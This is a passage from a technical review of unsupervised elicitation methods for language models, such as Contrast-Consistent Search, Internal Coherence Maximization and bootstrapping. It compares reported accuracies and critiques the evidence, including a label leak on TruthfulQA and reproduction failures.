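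A judge also helps more if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the answers. Lu and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong solutions when those solutions resembled the ones the judges tended to write for the same problems. This could explain why models from other families make better judges.

A single model can get some of the same benefit by judging in different ways. Song and colleagues found that Qwen-2 1.5B gained 5.3 points on GSM8K when they filtered its solutions by the probability it gave to "Correct", and 2.8 points when they filtered by its scores out of ten. It gained 7.7 points when they kept only solutions that passed both filters. The two judgements were only weakly correlated, so each caught mistakes that the other missed.

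The attempts also have to differ. Song and colleagues saw smaller gains when they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.5. More attempts give a poor judge more chances to pick a convincing wrong answer, and *From Approximation to Emergence* states that extra attempts help only if the judge's ranking correlates with correctness. In Song and colleagues' tournaments, each round generally added less than the one before. After five rounds, Qwen-1.5 32B and Llama-3.1 70B did slightly worse than picking solutions at random.

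Training a model on its own judgements may not require it to find the single best answer. Some methods take a good answer and a bad one from a larger set and train the model to prefer the good one. Jiang and colleagues point out that this is easier than their test, because the model only has to rank the two correctly.

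## How can a model's judgements become training labels without supervision?

If a model's judgements are right more often than chance, researchers can have it label a dataset and then train it on those labels. Using every judgement unchanged would also train the model on its mistakes, so the methods described here look for a set of labels that fit together. They assume that correct labels fit together better than mistaken ones.

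The argument is that a pretrained model represents the relevant concept, such as whether a solution is correct, so its judgements carry some signal, though perhaps a weak one. Because its errors are not all biased in the same way, comparing many judgements can correct some of the wrong ones. Training on the corrected labels then makes the model apply the concept reliably, without needing the right prompt.

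### What the argument needs from the model

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models trained to predict text learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. If a text has just claimed that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that represents the claim as false can better predict that the text will go on to call the Earth flat.

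One experiment tested this on small networks trained on invented facts, two to a sequence. In some sequences both facts were right, and in the rest both had random answers. The networks first memorised the facts. Later, their activations began to separate true sequences from false ones, which helped them predict the second fact. In the ideal case, this separation reduces prediction loss by one bit per sequence if half the sequences are false, but by only about 0.08 bits if 1% are.

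The evidence from real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, and a truthful article can report that something did not happen. In the experiments, "true" also means only the answer that appears most often in training, so a widely repeated myth could count as true.

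Some models may not represent the concept well enough. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used Internal Coherence Maximization to label which opinions fit a group, such as Democrats or the people of a particular country, and put the labelled examples into prompts. OLMo-3-7B, the weakest of the six models tested, did worse with these examples than with none on three of four datasets.

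Weak judgements can produce accurate labels if their errors are independent. If a model made 101 independent judgements of one claim, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But repeated judgements by one model are far from independent, since most of them will share any misconception the model has learned.

Internal Coherence Maximization compares labels on different claims instead, so its success depends more on the pattern of the errors than on their number. Suppose a model has labelled 100 solutions to math problems and 70 of the labels are right. If the 30 errors are scattered, correct arithmetic explains most of the labels and nothing simple explains the exceptions. A model shown 99 of the labels will then tend to predict the right label for the remaining solution. But if the 30 errors arose because the model accepted every neatly laid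 out solution and rejected every untidy one, neatness would explain all 100 labels, and comparing them would only reinforce the errors.

### Can a model learn from itself?

There is a natural objection to all this. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. If W is the world, θ a model, and θ′ the same model after training only on its own outputs, then

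I(W; θ′) ≤ I(W; θ)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Training a model on its own labels should therefore teach it nothing about the world.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept this and reply that the gain is computational, because training elicits knowledge the model already has. A multiplication table, for example, follows entirely from the rules of arithmetic, but someone who has memorised it answers faster and makes fewer mistakes.

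Huang and colleagues' main example is the most probable complete answer to a question. A model can easily calculate the probability of any answer it is given, but finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case. The method they call sharpening samples many answers and trains the model on the most probable, so that it later gives such answers at the first attempt. This helps only if probable answers tend to be good, and their guarantee for this simple version requires that the model already gives good answers a reasonable probability.

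The inequality is also less of an obstacle than it looks, because some of the information comes from outside the model. The dataset supplies questions and candidate answers, and people choose the wording of the task and the rules about which labels contradict each other. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short account by Wen, Ankner and colleagues of their method, says that the method still needs human input such as a description of the task. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) locates the missing supervision in pretraining, describing it as "already embedded in the pretrained prior". On this view, the process as a whole is supervised because it includes pretraining, even though the labelling step is not.

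If training only makes existing knowledge easier to use, a model should become more reliable without solving many problems it could not solve before. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* reports this pattern. After three rounds of training on its own outputs, Gemma 3 4B solved 44% of the problems in a reasoning benchmark on the first attempt, up from 31%. The share it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. The paper reports results for the best threshold for selecting training examples, so the first-attempt gain may be somewhat overstated.

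### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) for yes-or-no questions. CCS, the best-known forerunner of Internal Coherence Maximization, trains a probe on a model's activations without using correct labels or the model's own answers.

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" CCS makes two versions of it, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the model's activations for each. These differ in two ways: the versions end in different words, and one is true while the other is false. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions in the dataset from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. (If "Yes" were the right answer to every question, this would remove the difference in truth as well.)

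The probe then turns the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is. Training minimises the average over all questions of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A useless probe that always outputs 0.5 also meets this condition, but the second term gives it a loss of 0.25. The first term is still needed because a probe that always outputs 0 would otherwise have no loss, whereas with the first term its loss is 1. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" has a loss of only 0.01.

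A probe that gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" also has a loss of 0.01, because swapping the two probabilities changes neither term. So CCS can sort statements into two groups without establishing which group is true. Burns and colleagues calculated accuracy with each group treated as true and reported the higher figure, which uses one bit of information from the test labels. A probe that got 70% of the answers wrong would therefore count as 70% accurate. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, also chose whichever direction scored better.

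Burns and colleagues also describe a way to identify which group of statements is true and which is false without labels. Suppose "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" fall into different groups. One of them must be false, so the statement that both are true is also false, and the group it falls into is the false one. This requires the model to evaluate combined statements correctly, and they say only that it is possible in principle.

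CCS averaged 71% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67% for zero-shot prompting and 84% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues got 70% by simply using the direction along which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations varied most, so the details of the loss seem to matter little. Much of the accuracy apparently comes from the pairs themselves, whose members differ in little except truth once the average "Yes" and "No" activations are subtracted.

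To test whether CCS could find knowledge that a model's answers don't show, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers in front of the questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80% to 71%, while CCS stayed above 80%. Two other results weaken this evidence. Putting correct answers in front of the questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may simply have confused the model. CCS's accuracy also fell, from 81% to 73.5%, when it used activations from the part of UnifiedQA that writes the answer instead of the part that reads the question.

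CCS can work only if the model evaluates whether a statement is true while reading it; being able to do so when asked is not enough. CCS may also find a feature other than truth, because many features can differ consistently between two opposite statements.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization scores a set of labels

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), by Wen and colleagues, also uses consistency, but adds the requirement that the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. They call this mutual predictability. For a set D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it is

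P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

To calculate the term for example *i*, the software prompts the model with the other examples and their labels, followed by example *i* without its label, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the missing label. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the highest possible score is 0, which would mean that the model predicted every label with certainty.

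This also helps settle the direction that CCS leaves open. ICM's labels are the words "True" and "False", whose normal use the model has already learned. Examples can teach it that the two words are swapped, but the normal use is usually easier for it to predict. The difference largely disappears in a probe, which doesn't use words as labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues tried a probe inspired by mutual predictability, it did about as well as CCS.

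The second part of the score counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

Here c is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The sum covers both orders of every pair, so each contradiction counts twice. The total score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability relative to consistency.

Checking judgements for consistency can catch errors that single judgements don't reveal. Davidson and colleagues found models that accepted both an old fact and its update. A rule that allows only one right answer would flag this conflict, but it could not determine which answer to drop. That choice would depend on which label was more predictable given the other examples.

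The rules differ between the three datasets. In Alpaca, the claims "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must get opposite labels. In GSM8K, two solutions with different final answers cannot both be true. Shrivastava and colleagues add that two solutions with the same final answer must get the same label. This rule will sometimes be wrong, because the golden labels also depend on the reasoning. Wen and colleagues say the rules prevent the model from giving every example the same label. That is true for Alpaca, but in GSM8K the model could label every solution "False" without contradiction.

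According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule for TruthfulQA is that two answers to a question must get the same label if their golden labels match, and opposite labels if they don't. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but that cannot be the whole rule, because a question in this dataset has about three true answers on average.

This gives the method some information about the right answers. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and four of the answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same golden label, so ICM must mark all of them true or all of them false. If the model judges one wrong with high confidence, ICM can label the other three correctly without the model judging them. The TruthfulQA results are therefore not entirely unsupervised.

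### Four statements about lying and unit tests

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small automatic checks of a program, and hacking them means getting a program to pass without doing what it is meant to do. Statements 1 and 2 must get opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4. Wen and colleagues explain that "False, True, False, True" should score highest, but give no numbers. The table uses invented probabilities and their starting value of α = 50.

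| Labels | Probability of each label given the others (invented) | P | I | U = 50P − I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True (correct) | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False (inverted) | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The inverted labels are consistent with each other, but they are harder for the model to predict because they conflict with its concept of harmlessness. They rightly score far below the correct labels.

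However, labelling every example "True" gives the best score. Three examples marked "True" make a fourth "True" very easy to predict, and the penalty for two contradictions, each counted twice, is only 4. With these probabilities, the correct labels would score best only if α were below about 18.5, and even the lower values that Wen and colleagues sometimes use, 20 and 30, are above that. They also found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM needs a separate step to repair them.

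### How the search works

In these experiments, GSM8K and TruthfulQA each have 2,560 training examples. There are 2²⁵⁶⁰ ways to label each dataset's examples. ICM cannot try them all, so it builds up a set of labels gradually.

The search starts with eight randomly chosen examples and gives them random labels. With no labelled examples, the model would have to judge zero-shot, and base models often do no better than chance that way. Wen and colleagues also tried starting with labels for every example, either random or taken from zero-shot judgements, but the search often got stuck. Eight examples seem to be enough to show the model the task without adding too many wrong labels.

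At each step, the software picks an unlabelled example or returns to one that is already labelled, which lets it correct earlier mistakes. It favours unlabelled examples that a consistency rule connects to labelled ones, for instance by making them 100 times more likely to be picked. The model then gives the example whichever label it assigns a higher probability, given all the other labels.

If the new label contradicts an existing one, the software tries every consistent combination of labels for the two examples and picks the one with the highest score. It does this before ICM decides whether to keep the new label, because otherwise a correct label could be rejected for contradicting an earlier mistake. But the published pseudocode seems to keep a repair only if it raises the score. Taken literally, this would leave the all-"True" labels in the example above unrepaired, since even the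 correct labels score lower.

ICM then compares the score after the step with the score before. If it has risen, the change stays. If it has fallen by an amount d, the change stays with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls with the number of steps *n*:

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n))

This is a form of simulated annealing, a search method that accepts many bad changes early on, to avoid getting stuck, and fewer later. A change that lowers the score by 5, for example, has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step, 6% at the hundredth and 2% at the thousandth. The minimum of 0.01 has no practical effect, because T is still about 1 after 10,000 steps.

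In the formula as printed, every new label adds a negative term to P, so even a label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 unless it makes other labels easier to predict. The search should therefore slow down sharply as the set grows. Wen and colleagues say that a high α can cause too many rejections, and they lower it in those cases. But in a test with 128 examples, ICM needed only two to four steps per example on average. Either new labels usually make the others easier to predict, or the software differs from the formula, perhaps by averaging the terms instead of adding them. With an average, the correct labels in the four-statement example would score slightly higher than the all-"True" ones, at −5.3 against −6.6.

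The search can also get stuck in a consistent mistake. If it reaches the inverted labels in the example, each with a probability of 0.7, the model will choose the same label again for whichever statement the search picks next, because it is still the more probable one. There are no contradictions to repair, and a higher temperature wouldn't help, since it affects only whether ICM accepts a change, not which change it proposes. ICM therefore depends on the model's understanding of the task to get the early labels right, while there are few labels to imitate. This seems to work at least sometimes, since on TruthfulQA starting with entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately.

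When the search ends, researchers can put the labelled examples into a prompt or fine-tune the model on them. The fine-tuned model should then be able to judge new claims without any examples in the prompt.

### A version for large datasets

ICM is slow because each step requires the model to process every labelled example again. Labelling 256 examples therefore takes at least 32,000 runs of the model, and doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the work. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B on four Nvidia H200 chips. The examples also must fit in a single prompt, which is impossible when each is thousands of tokens long.

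For training an assistant, Wen and colleagues therefore used a version that replaces prompting with fine-tuning:

1. The pretrained model labels the whole dataset. Where labels contradict each other, the most confident one stays and the others change to match it.
2. The software splits the data into several parts. For each part, it fine-tunes a model on all the others and uses that model to relabel the part left out.
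3. It repairs contradictions as before, combines the new labels, trains the model on them and repeats the process.

Relabelling each part with a model trained on the others should make the labels more predictable from one another. But this version never calculates the score U, has no temperature, and cannot reject a change. It also starts from the model's own labels for every example, a starting point that often trapped the original search. It is a different algorithm based on the same idea, so success with one version is only indirect evidence that the other works.

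### Why should coherent labels be correct?

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of labels as the logarithm of its joint probability, which is the probability of the first label, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A coherent set takes few bits to describe, if the bits for each label are counted as Donoway and colleagues count them.

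In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% use mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on fries, with all four combinations equally common at 17.5%. If we guess the two sauces separately, we don't pick mayonnaise for either food, because each alternative is more common (35% versus 30%). But the most common combination is mayonnaise on both. Judging answers together can therefore give a better overall guess than judging each one alone.

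ICM's mutual predictability is slightly different because it measures how well each label can be predicted from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Suppose only 1% of people used mayonnaise on both, and nobody used it on just one. Each choice would still predict the other perfectly, so this pair would get the highest possible mutual predictability despite having the lowest joint probability of the five combinations. Mutual predictability can therefore favour labels that predict each other well but are unlikely as a whole. Qiu and colleagues mention a similar worry in philosophy, where some argue that beliefs which justify each other are circular.

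They also propose a different search, Gibbs sampling, which picks an example and draws its label at random according to the model's probabilities. At the ordinary setting, a label with a probability of 0.7 would change 30% of the time, so the search could in principle escape the inverted labels, but this might take a very long time, especially at settings that strongly favour the most probable labels.

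Qiu and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy for a method that combines some correct labels with a preference for coherence. The bound is better when the model already assigns high probability to the correct set of labels, which is why a pretrained model is a good starting point. But if a dataset has 2,560 examples and the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the bound guarantees nothing without about 1,600 correct labels. The researchers offer only a conjecture for labelling without any correct labels supplied, which is what ICM is meant to do.

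## How accurate are the labels, and what makes them accurate?

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) has no theoretical guarantee of finding correct labels, so researchers have tested it on datasets with golden labels. On small training sets, models trained on ICM's labels have come within about a point of models trained on golden labels. But much simpler methods come almost as close, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to ICM.

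### Results on four tasks

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 2,560 training examples for GSM8K, 2,560 for TruthfulQA and 2,048 for Alpaca. They fine-tuned the base model on these labels and tested it on new examples. For the fourth task, guessing a blogger's gender, they put labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. The model was Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and the 70B version for the rest. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the variation across three runs.

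| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM | Labels from people or the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 75.1 ± 0.7 | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 78.1 ± 0.5 (golden) |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 81.9 ± 1.6 | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 92.0 ± 1.0 (golden) |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 65.2 ± 0.5 | 68.0 ± 0.7 | 65.5 ± 0.6 (one person each) |
| Author's gender | about 65 | not tested | 77.0 ± 0.0 | 79.7 ± 0.4 | 80.5 ± 0.3 (golden) |

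The variation across runs does not include the sampling error from the choice of test examples. Alpaca has 933 test examples, so this error alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 2.5-point lead over human labels is therefore suggestive but not firm. The human training labels are also rather noisy, since one person labelled each example, while the test labels are majority votes of four.

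On the gender task, people labeled 53.8% of the 48 training pairs correctly, compared with 60% of the test pairs. The human labels that Wen and colleagues put in the prompt were therefore barely better than chance. They fairly represent what human supervision can offer on this task, but they are an easy baseline to beat.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the earlier unsupervised method, did much worse than ICM, even though Wen and colleagues used the test labels to pick its best layer and direction. Part of the difference may come from fine-tuning, because they used ICM's labels to fine-tune the whole model or a sizeable add-on to it, while CCS only trains a small probe on the model's activations.

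Wen and colleagues show that a base model that judges badly when simply asked can be made to judge well without being given correct labels. The models' zero-shot judgments were at or near chance on the first three tasks. The study does not show that the models judge better than they answer, because Wen and colleagues tested only judging and did not ask the models to solve the GSM8K problems or answer the TruthfulQA questions.

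For GSM8K, judging can be roughly compared with answering. The 77% judging accuracy becomes 54% when corrected for guessing, and Song and colleagues found that Llama-3 8B, a close relative of the model used here, solved 46% of the problems. However, the judge had been fine-tuned for its task and the solver had not, so the eight-point difference is not good evidence of a gap between judging and answering.

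These benchmarks are public and may be in the models' pretraining data. Wen and colleagues reply that zero-shot accuracy was near chance and that they had changed the question format. The first point is weak, because a model that fails to follow the task can score at chance even if it has memorised the answers.

### Why some wrong labels do little harm

Wen and colleagues prompted the Llama models with ICM's labels and with equally accurate labels whose errors were placed at random. ICM's labels did substantially better on every task, which suggests that they don't work merely because fine-tuning and prompting tolerate some errors.

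Mahbub and colleagues ran a similar test on opinions and preferences, with six models and four datasets, and ICM's labels did better in 23 of 24 cases. For the opinions of people in 13 countries, the labels from Llama 3.1 70B were 72–89% accurate, with an average of 81%. Yet they worked as well as golden labels when used as examples in a prompt, where 71.7% of answers to new questions were correct, compared with 71.2% for golden labels.

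The size of the effect is uncertain. Mahbub and colleagues report a gain of about eight points on this dataset over equally accurate labels with random errors, but their detailed results show a gain of 4.7 points (71.7% against 67.0%), with a tie in one of the four parts of the data.

Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels do better because they agree with the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors probably fall on claims that the model would misjudge anyway, so they do little to change its behaviour. Random errors also fall on easy claims, and a prompt that marks an obviously correct sum as false makes the task harder to identify. Coherent labels would then be good at getting a model to apply its existing concept of correctness, including any mistakes in that concept.

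The ranking might reverse with enough data. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, 80% of the labels on any kind of claim are still right, and a model trained on very many of them can learn to ignore the errors. It cannot learn to ignore them if all claims of a certain kind have the wrong label. Neither study tested whether the ranking reverses with more data.

Wen and colleagues also varied the labels of the few examples that the search starts from. On TruthfulQA with Llama 8B, starting from random labels gave about the same average accuracy as starting from golden labels, with slightly more variation. Accuracy dropped only moderately even when all the starting labels were wrong, which they credit to the search's ability to correct earlier labels. Recovery may be unusually easy on TruthfulQA, though, because its consistency rule links all the answers to a question, so fixing one label can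 fix several.

In a third test, Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules. On Alpaca, the search then almost always gave every example the same label. On TruthfulQA, the results were only moderately worse. They concluded that mutual predictability matters most and that consistency mainly prevents the search from collapsing to a single label.

### Simpler methods that come close

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reached a different view by building up from simple methods instead of removing parts of ICM. (The two papers share an author, Fabien Roger.) They measured how much of the difference between zero-shot prompting and golden labels each method recovered:

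share recovered = (method's accuracy − zero-shot accuracy) / (accuracy with golden labels − zero-shot accuracy)

For example, if zero-shot accuracy is 50% and golden labels give 70%, a method that reaches 66% has recovered 80% of the difference. For fine-tuning, the starting point is the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

Their main alternative to ICM is bootstrapping, which uses a model's predictions as examples for its next predictions. The model first labels some examples zero-shot. It then labels a new set using a prompt that contains eight of the first examples, half marked "True" and half "False", and those new labels go into a longer prompt of 128 examples. In the fine-tuning version, the model labels 512 examples, trains on them, and then labels the next 512. Between rounds, the software can repair contradictions. Bootstrapping does not maximise an overall score or use annealing.

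| Method | Share recovered by prompting | Share recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

How much each part helped depended on the dataset. On Alpaca, random labels in a prompt already worked about as well as golden ones, so bootstrapping could add little. On TruthfulQA, each round of bootstrapping helped, while on GSM8K it took two rounds to make much difference. Keeping only the most confident predictions helped at first on TruthfulQA but added little after more rounds.

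On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% zero-shot, ten points more than Wen and colleagues did, and are not sure why. With golden labels they got about 78%. If their figures are right, zero-shot prompting gives most of the model's advantage over people and leaves only about three points for any elicitation method to recover. Random labels made the model worse on this task, but bootstrapping matched golden labels.

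The comparison with ICM is not quite fair. Shrivastava and colleagues could not get ICM to run reliably, so they used the accuracies that Wen and colleagues had published. Wen and colleagues' prompts contained the stray space described earlier, which may have lowered ICM's accuracy as well as the zero-shot baseline's.

In a comment under Wen and colleagues' announcement of ICM, the mentor of the follow-up project was "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who had also tried to replicate the method, agreed that consistency seemed to matter much more, as did the words that name the concept in each prompt, such as "truthfulness".

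But bootstrapping also tends to make labels mutually predictable, because it chooses new labels that are likely under the model given earlier ones. Shrivastava and colleagues point this out, and Qiu and colleagues argue that simple bootstrapping approximates the search for coherent labels in their theory. The results therefore suggest that ICM's score and search are unnecessary on these datasets, but they do not show that coherence is unimportant.

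### How consistency helps a model that judges at chance

On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on zero-shot labels with their contradictions repaired worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on golden labels. This may seem odd, since Wen and colleagues had found that zero-shot judgements on both datasets were no better than guessing.

A bias towards one verdict can explain it. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.62 for the claim that Reply A is better than Reply B, and 0.58 for the claim that B is better than A. If each claim is labelled separately, both are labelled "True". Only one can be right, so a model that always does this scores exactly 50%, even if it usually gives the correct claim the higher probability. The consistency rule allows only one "True", and the software assigns it to the claim with the higher probability, so the labels will be good if that claim is usually the right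 one.

A model can rank claims usefully even when its accuracy is near 50%, as in Kadavath and colleagues' early tests of P(True). Comparing the two claims removes the model's bias toward one label, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to use the ranking even when it sees only one claim. Bootstrapping may correct the same bias by putting equal numbers of "True" and "False" labels in the prompt. Equal numbers suit benchmarks where about half the claims are true, but Canavan and colleagues argue that the split is often uneven in practice.

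The rule needs several candidate answers to the same question, at least in the training data. For GSM8K, the software marks the highest-scoring solution as true, along with any others that reach the same numerical answer, and rejects the rest. If no solution scores above the threshold, it rejects them all.

### How the TruthfulQA rule gives away answers

For TruthfulQA, the consistency rule removes a bias, and it can also correct the model's mistakes because it is based on the golden labels.

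In the earlier example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to the question about Europe's biggest city without a national government. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the model gives "True" a probability of 0.7 for Saint Petersburg and 0.05 for each of the others. If each answer is judged separately, Saint Petersburg is wrongly labeled "True". Adding the correct rule that only one city can be the biggest would not fix this error, because only one answer is labeled "True".

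The rule used here makes all four share a label, which leaves only two possibilities. If the four judgements are independent, their joint probabilities are:

all true: 0.7 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.00009

all false: 0.3 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.26

"All false" wins easily, and the mistake about Saint Petersburg disappears. Shrivastava and colleagues describe a second leak. Four different cities cannot all be the biggest, so a prompt that marks them all true contradicts itself. The contradiction may make the model less confident in those labels, which would also favour the correct set.

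The effect could be large. Each question has about seven answers, and the rule reduces the 128 possible sets of labels to two. If a model judged seven answers independently, with a 70% chance of being right on each, choosing the set that matches most of its judgments would give the correct labels 87% of the time. The real gain must be smaller, because a model's errors on the same question tend to be correlated.

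The leak may explain why ICM's labels beat GPT-4o's by nine points on TruthfulQA but by only two or three on the other tasks. GPT-4o labelled each example by a majority vote of ten samples, apparently without using the rule. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of their own results, so among other checks they reran ICM on a copy of the data without labels. But the datasets also contain identifiers that record which combinations of labels are allowed. If the copy kept these, the check could not have revealed the leak.

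Still, the leak probably does not explain most of the TruthfulQA result. Without the consistency rule, accuracy was only moderately lower, and bootstrapping still moved it towards the accuracy of golden labels.

### When there are more labels

GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many training examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on golden labels improved by about ten points. The unsupervised methods improved less, and in most cases they did not improve at all. Some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented the collapse, but adding data still did not improve the results.

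Shrivastava and colleagues think that larger training runs teach the model something new instead of only eliciting what it already has. A model's own labels cannot teach it anything new. A larger set of these labels also contains more copies of the same mistakes, which may play a part. Nobody has tested ICM at this size, but I see no strong reason to expect it to avoid either problem.

Wen and colleagues' experiments with reward models support the same conclusion. They trained base versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet to judge which of two replies is better, using the version of ICM that relies on fine-tuning, and tested them on a benchmark called RewardBench. With ICM labels on 5,000 pairs, Haiku scored 69% and Sonnet 79%. Haiku's score was 15 points higher, and Sonnet's six points higher, than with high-quality human labels on 512 pairs.

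When humans labelled all 5,000 pairs, ICM was slightly better for Haiku, but human labels were better for Sonnet. Much of the difference came from two difficult parts of the benchmark, one on chat and one on mathematics, where most of the reward models were close to guessing but Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues expect ICM's advantage over a small set of human labels to grow with more unlabelled data, because such data is practically unlimited, but the results with 30,000 examples give reason to doubt this.

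### Trouble reproducing the method

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official ICM code on Alpaca and the gender task, and confirmed with Wen and colleagues that their settings matched the original experiments. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the gender task, they reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Other researchers reported similar problems to them.

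Stopping the search when label accuracy peaked would have given better labels, but finding that point requires correct labels, which an unsupervised method is not supposed to have.

Others have got the method to work. One of Wen's co-authors replicated the findings on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code. Mahbub and colleagues ran each search from several random starting points and kept the highest-scoring labels. Choosing labels by score requires no correct labels and may protect against a single bad run. The failures therefore suggest that ICM is unreliable, not that the original results were wrong.

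Compute is another obstacle, because the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 2,560 examples in one search would take at least 3.3 million runs. Splitting them into ten searches of 256 would take about 330,000, but each search would check coherence only within its own batch. The compute needed for bootstrapping grows in proportion to the data, and Shrivastava and colleagues labelled 1,000 Alpaca examples in about 40 minutes.

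### Moral judgements and opinions

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions with four base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The first dataset was 2,024 everyday judgements sampled from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Crowd workers provided the golden labels, so accuracy here means agreement with their moral views.

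ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. With zero-shot prompting, Llama 3.1 8B was only slightly better than chance, while the 70B version already reached about 75%. Fine-tuning the models on their own labels raised accuracy slightly further, and for three of the four models it worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels. But Alizadeh and colleagues say the models fine-tuned on human labels were post-trained chat models, so the two groups of models differed in more than their labels.

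The test on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral theory, used 1,024 examples from each of four parts. Accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 65% to 86% for Llama 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. Judgements about justice and duties also improved a lot. Accuracy improved least on the utilitarian part, which asks which of two events is more pleasant. It rose from 52% to 60% for Llama 8B, from 49% to 60% for Mistral 7B, and from 76% to 82% for Llama 70B.

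Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Some of the comparisons are also close. For example, one compares a little brother giggling during hide and seek with the game tiring him out enough to nap without whining.

The third test used 8,094 statements that a particular group of people has, or should have, a certain human right. Base models failed to affirm the right in 12% of cases and chat models in 10%, compared with 4% for ICM. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in social bias. But the desired answer is apparently "True" for every statement, and ICM is prone to giving everything the same label. It could get a perfect score by labelling every statement "True", so its lower failure rate may not reflect fairer judgement.

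The study did not compare ICM with randomly labelled examples or bootstrapping, so it cannot show whether ICM's search was needed. Mahbub and colleagues did include random labels, but not bootstrapping, in their test on the opinions of 13 countries. Prompts with random labels gave 61.4% accuracy, compared with 63.9% for the same chat model with no examples and 71.7% for ICM, so the content of the labels clearly mattered here. A chat model can already answer such questions without examples, so it may gain less than a base model from seeing the format.

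They did find that ICM's confidence can show where human help is most useful. For the three countries with the worst results, they asked for the correct label on the question where ICM was least certain, once in each of the four parts of the data. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the questions at random. They tested only one search setting on selected countries, so the gain may not be as large in other tests.

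### Which claims survive

There is good evidence that base models can learn to judge well from their own labels. Several methods achieve this on mathematics and preferences, which the TruthfulQA leak does not affect. Such labels match golden ones for a few thousand training examples, but probably not for tens of thousands.

ICM's advantage over human labels depends on who provides the labels. It holds over labels from people guessing a blogger's gender, and perhaps over those from single annotators on Alpaca, but not over 5,000 high-quality labels given to a strong model.

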